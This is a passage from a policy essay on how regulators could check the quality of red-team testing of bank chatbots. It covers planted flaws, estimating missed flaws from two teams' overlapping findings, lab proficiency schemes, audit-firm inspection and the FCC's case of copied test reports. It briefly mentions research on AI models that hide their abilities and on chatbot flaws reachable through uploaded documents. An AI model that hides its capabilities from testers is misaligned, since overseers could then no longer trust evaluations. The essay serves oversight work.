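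In Britain, the AI Security Institute is the obvious body to build such tests for sector regulators, since its researchers led the exercise on models that hide their ability. It may not have time for bank chatbots, so a university could build the tests under contract and the new Centre for AI Measurement could run the scoring. Wang's team of three made its biased models from a small open-weight model and public exam questions. The sector regulator would still have to specify which harms to test for. Testing firms shouldn't build the flaws, because they are the ones being tested.

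No regulator seems to have published the cost of this. As a rough guess, 20 flaws might take 40 person-days to build and check. If ten firms each spent 20 person-days looking for them, the round would take 240 person-days, mostly the testers' time. The regulator could make participation a condition of joining its panel, so the firms would bear the cost of their time and presumably pass it on to banks. Testers change jobs and talk to each other, so knowledge of the flaws would spread and the builders would need a new set for every round.

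### Counting what two teams have in common

Planting flaws takes preparation, but an authority can also estimate what testers missed by comparing the findings of two teams that attacked the same system separately. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the bank's chatbot, another finds 15, and 10 flaws appear in both sets. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all the flaws. If its 15 flaws are half the total, there are about 30. The general formula multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the number of flaws both found, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither has found. By this estimate, the first team found about 67 per cent of the flaws and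 the second found 50 per cent.

The estimate is too low when both teams look in the same places. Suppose the chatbot has 60 flaws, 30 that anyone can reach through the chat and 30 in the way it reads uploaded documents. If both teams test only the chat, they could easily produce the numbers above. The formula would give 30 flaws, and the supervisor would believe that 5 remained when the true figure was 35. This is the error to expect, since red teams often use the same software. The estimate is too high when the teams divide the work between them. If only 3 flaws appeared on both lists because one team concentrated on the chat and the other on documents, the formula would give 100.

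Someone also has to decide which findings count as the same flaw. Two testers may describe one leak in different words, or a single weakness may produce a dozen different harmful answers. If a strict judge counted 8 shared flaws instead of 10, the estimate of undiscovered flaws would rise from 5 to about 10. With 12 shared flaws, it would fall to 2. The person matching the findings needs some technical knowledge, and the supervisor should ask how the estimate changes if the borderline cases are decided differently.

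The biggest drawback is that the method doesn't work if neither team finds anything serious, because there is no overlap to count. The teams could compare their minor findings instead, but a team that is good at finding rude answers may be bad at finding leaks.

Engineers have for years used the overlap between software inspectors' findings to estimate how many defects the inspectors missed, and researchers have begun trying this on AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete records of what AI agents did. Its data are synthetic, so it can't show how well the method works on real red teams. The main cost is a second full test. Some banks already buy more than one, and in those cases the supervisor needs only the raw lists of findings. Planting a few flaws in an unusual place, such as the document route, would also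 show whether both teams were failing to look there.

### Known samples for medical laboratories

Medical laboratories have faced regular tests with known answers for decades. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories that do more than the simplest tests to join a proficiency scheme. For most substances, the organiser sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least four right. For blood groups, it must get all five right. Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's, and a laboratory that sends them to another laboratory for a second opinion can lose its certificate.

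One round of five samples proves little, because a laboratory that is right only 60 per cent of the time would still pass about one round in three. The regulator therefore reacts mainly to repeated failures, and several rounds a year let it judge a laboratory fairly quickly. The laboratories pay the organisers a fee to take part, and preparing the samples costs each one little because many laboratories analyse the same batch.

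A regulator could run the same scheme for red teams by sending every firm on its panel identical copies of a chatbot with planted flaws. Every laboratory's blood sample contains the same known amount of glucose, but the right attack on a planted flaw might work only once in a hundred attempts. Before each round, the organiser would have to confirm that a competent attacker could trigger every flaw within the time allowed. Otherwise, a team might fail through bad luck.

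Laboratories usually know which samples come from the scheme and can take more care with them. Testing firms could do the same by assigning their best people to the exam and trainees to the bank's product. To avoid this, a regulator could ask a bank to hire the firm in the normal way and hand over the flawed copy as if it were the real product. This would cost more, because the bank would pay for a test it didn't need, but it would measure the quality of testing that banks normally get.

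### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

In financial auditing, regulators examine the auditor's work, not the client's accounts. In the United States, this is done by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Brundage and colleagues took as the model for their proposed inspectorate of AI auditors. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often because they look risky, and read the working papers. In the most serious kind of deficiency, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. The client's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

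*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the Big Four's inspected audits in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. The 2025 rate was 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. The next two firms did much worse, with 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. Audits of brokerage firms did worse still. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66 per cent for 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before.

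CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the improvement. It calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to 17 per cent, and calls it strange that the PCAOB did not explain the rest of the fall. Either better audits or gentler inspections would lower the rate. The PCAOB's budget shrank by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent over the past year, according to the Canadian Accountant. This doesn't prove that inspectors became less strict, but outsiders can't rule it out. If inspectors also had to review a few files with planted errors, a drop in their detection rate would be visible.

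The rate has also moved up and down before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports a Big Four rate of 12 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2022. Small samples explain some of the differences between firms in any one year. Deloitte's 5 per cent comes from three deficient audits out of 64, and even if the inspectors had chosen those audits at random, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 13 per cent.

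In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected 116 audits for its 2026 review. It judged that 79 per cent needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). The other 21 per cent isn't comparable with the American 8 per cent, because the two regulators grade audits differently. *Annual Review of Audit Quality* (FRC, 2026) says the FRC's supervisors also assess each firm's governance, culture and working processes. For a red-teaming firm, that might mean checking whether senior staff read junior testers' transcripts.

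A similar inspectorate would suit red teaming quite well, because inspectors could choose ten of a firm's tests and read the contracts, drafts and transcripts without attacking any systems themselves. They would see whether the testers gave up too early or never tried attacks through uploaded documents. They would be less likely to notice that the testers had missed an attack if the inspectors hadn't thought of it either. The American results suggest that a regulator shouldn't judge small testing firms by the record of large ones, which matters here because many specialist red teams are small.

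Even after budget cuts, listed companies and brokers now pay $306 million a year to support the PCAOB, which inspects American auditors. An inspectorate for red teaming could be far cheaper because the market is much smaller, but it would compete with the testers for the same few specialists.

### American device testing and the copied reports

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on private laboratories that it recognises to measure the radio signals of wireless devices before sale. A private certification body then reads the laboratory's report and grants the approval, much as notified bodies do for medical devices in Europe. Certification bodies must also re-test a sample of the products they have approved, and FCC guidance has set that sample at about one in twenty. That is a much smaller share than the one in five readings that the colleges repeated in Gujarat, and each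 body re-tests devices that it approved itself, so it has some reason to want them to pass.

In June 2026 the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reported that 33 device approvals had apparently relied on identical test reports from one of these laboratories, SLG-CPC in Dongguan, China, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor review by its staff. The FCC has started to withdraw the laboratory's recognition.

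Most of the FCC's recent rules deal with who controls a laboratory. The FCC (2025) barred laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies controlled by "untrustworthy actors" who threaten national security. By April 2026 it had refused or removed 23 laboratories. The FCC (2026) then proposed to phase out recognition of all laboratories in countries that have no agreement to accept American ones. These rules may protect American networks from hostile governments, but a laboratory's country is weak evidence of whether it measures radio signals correctly. A ban by country would remove honest laboratories along with dishonest ones, and would not catch an American laboratory that copied its reports.

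Some of the less prominent measures from April are more useful for checking a tester's work. Laboratories must disclose where they test and how many people do the testing, so an official can notice if a laboratory produces more reports than its staff would have time for. The FCC also created a confidential channel for people in the industry to report violations, and promised better checks on products already on sale. In a separate notice, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on modernising its data analysis.

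Software could have found SLG-CPC's copies by comparing each new report with the old ones. The FCA could run the same comparison on red-team reports if it collected them from every bank. No one would need to understand the attacks to notice that two chatbots had given the same 2,400 answers word for word. A single bank could not make this check, because it sees only the report it paid for.
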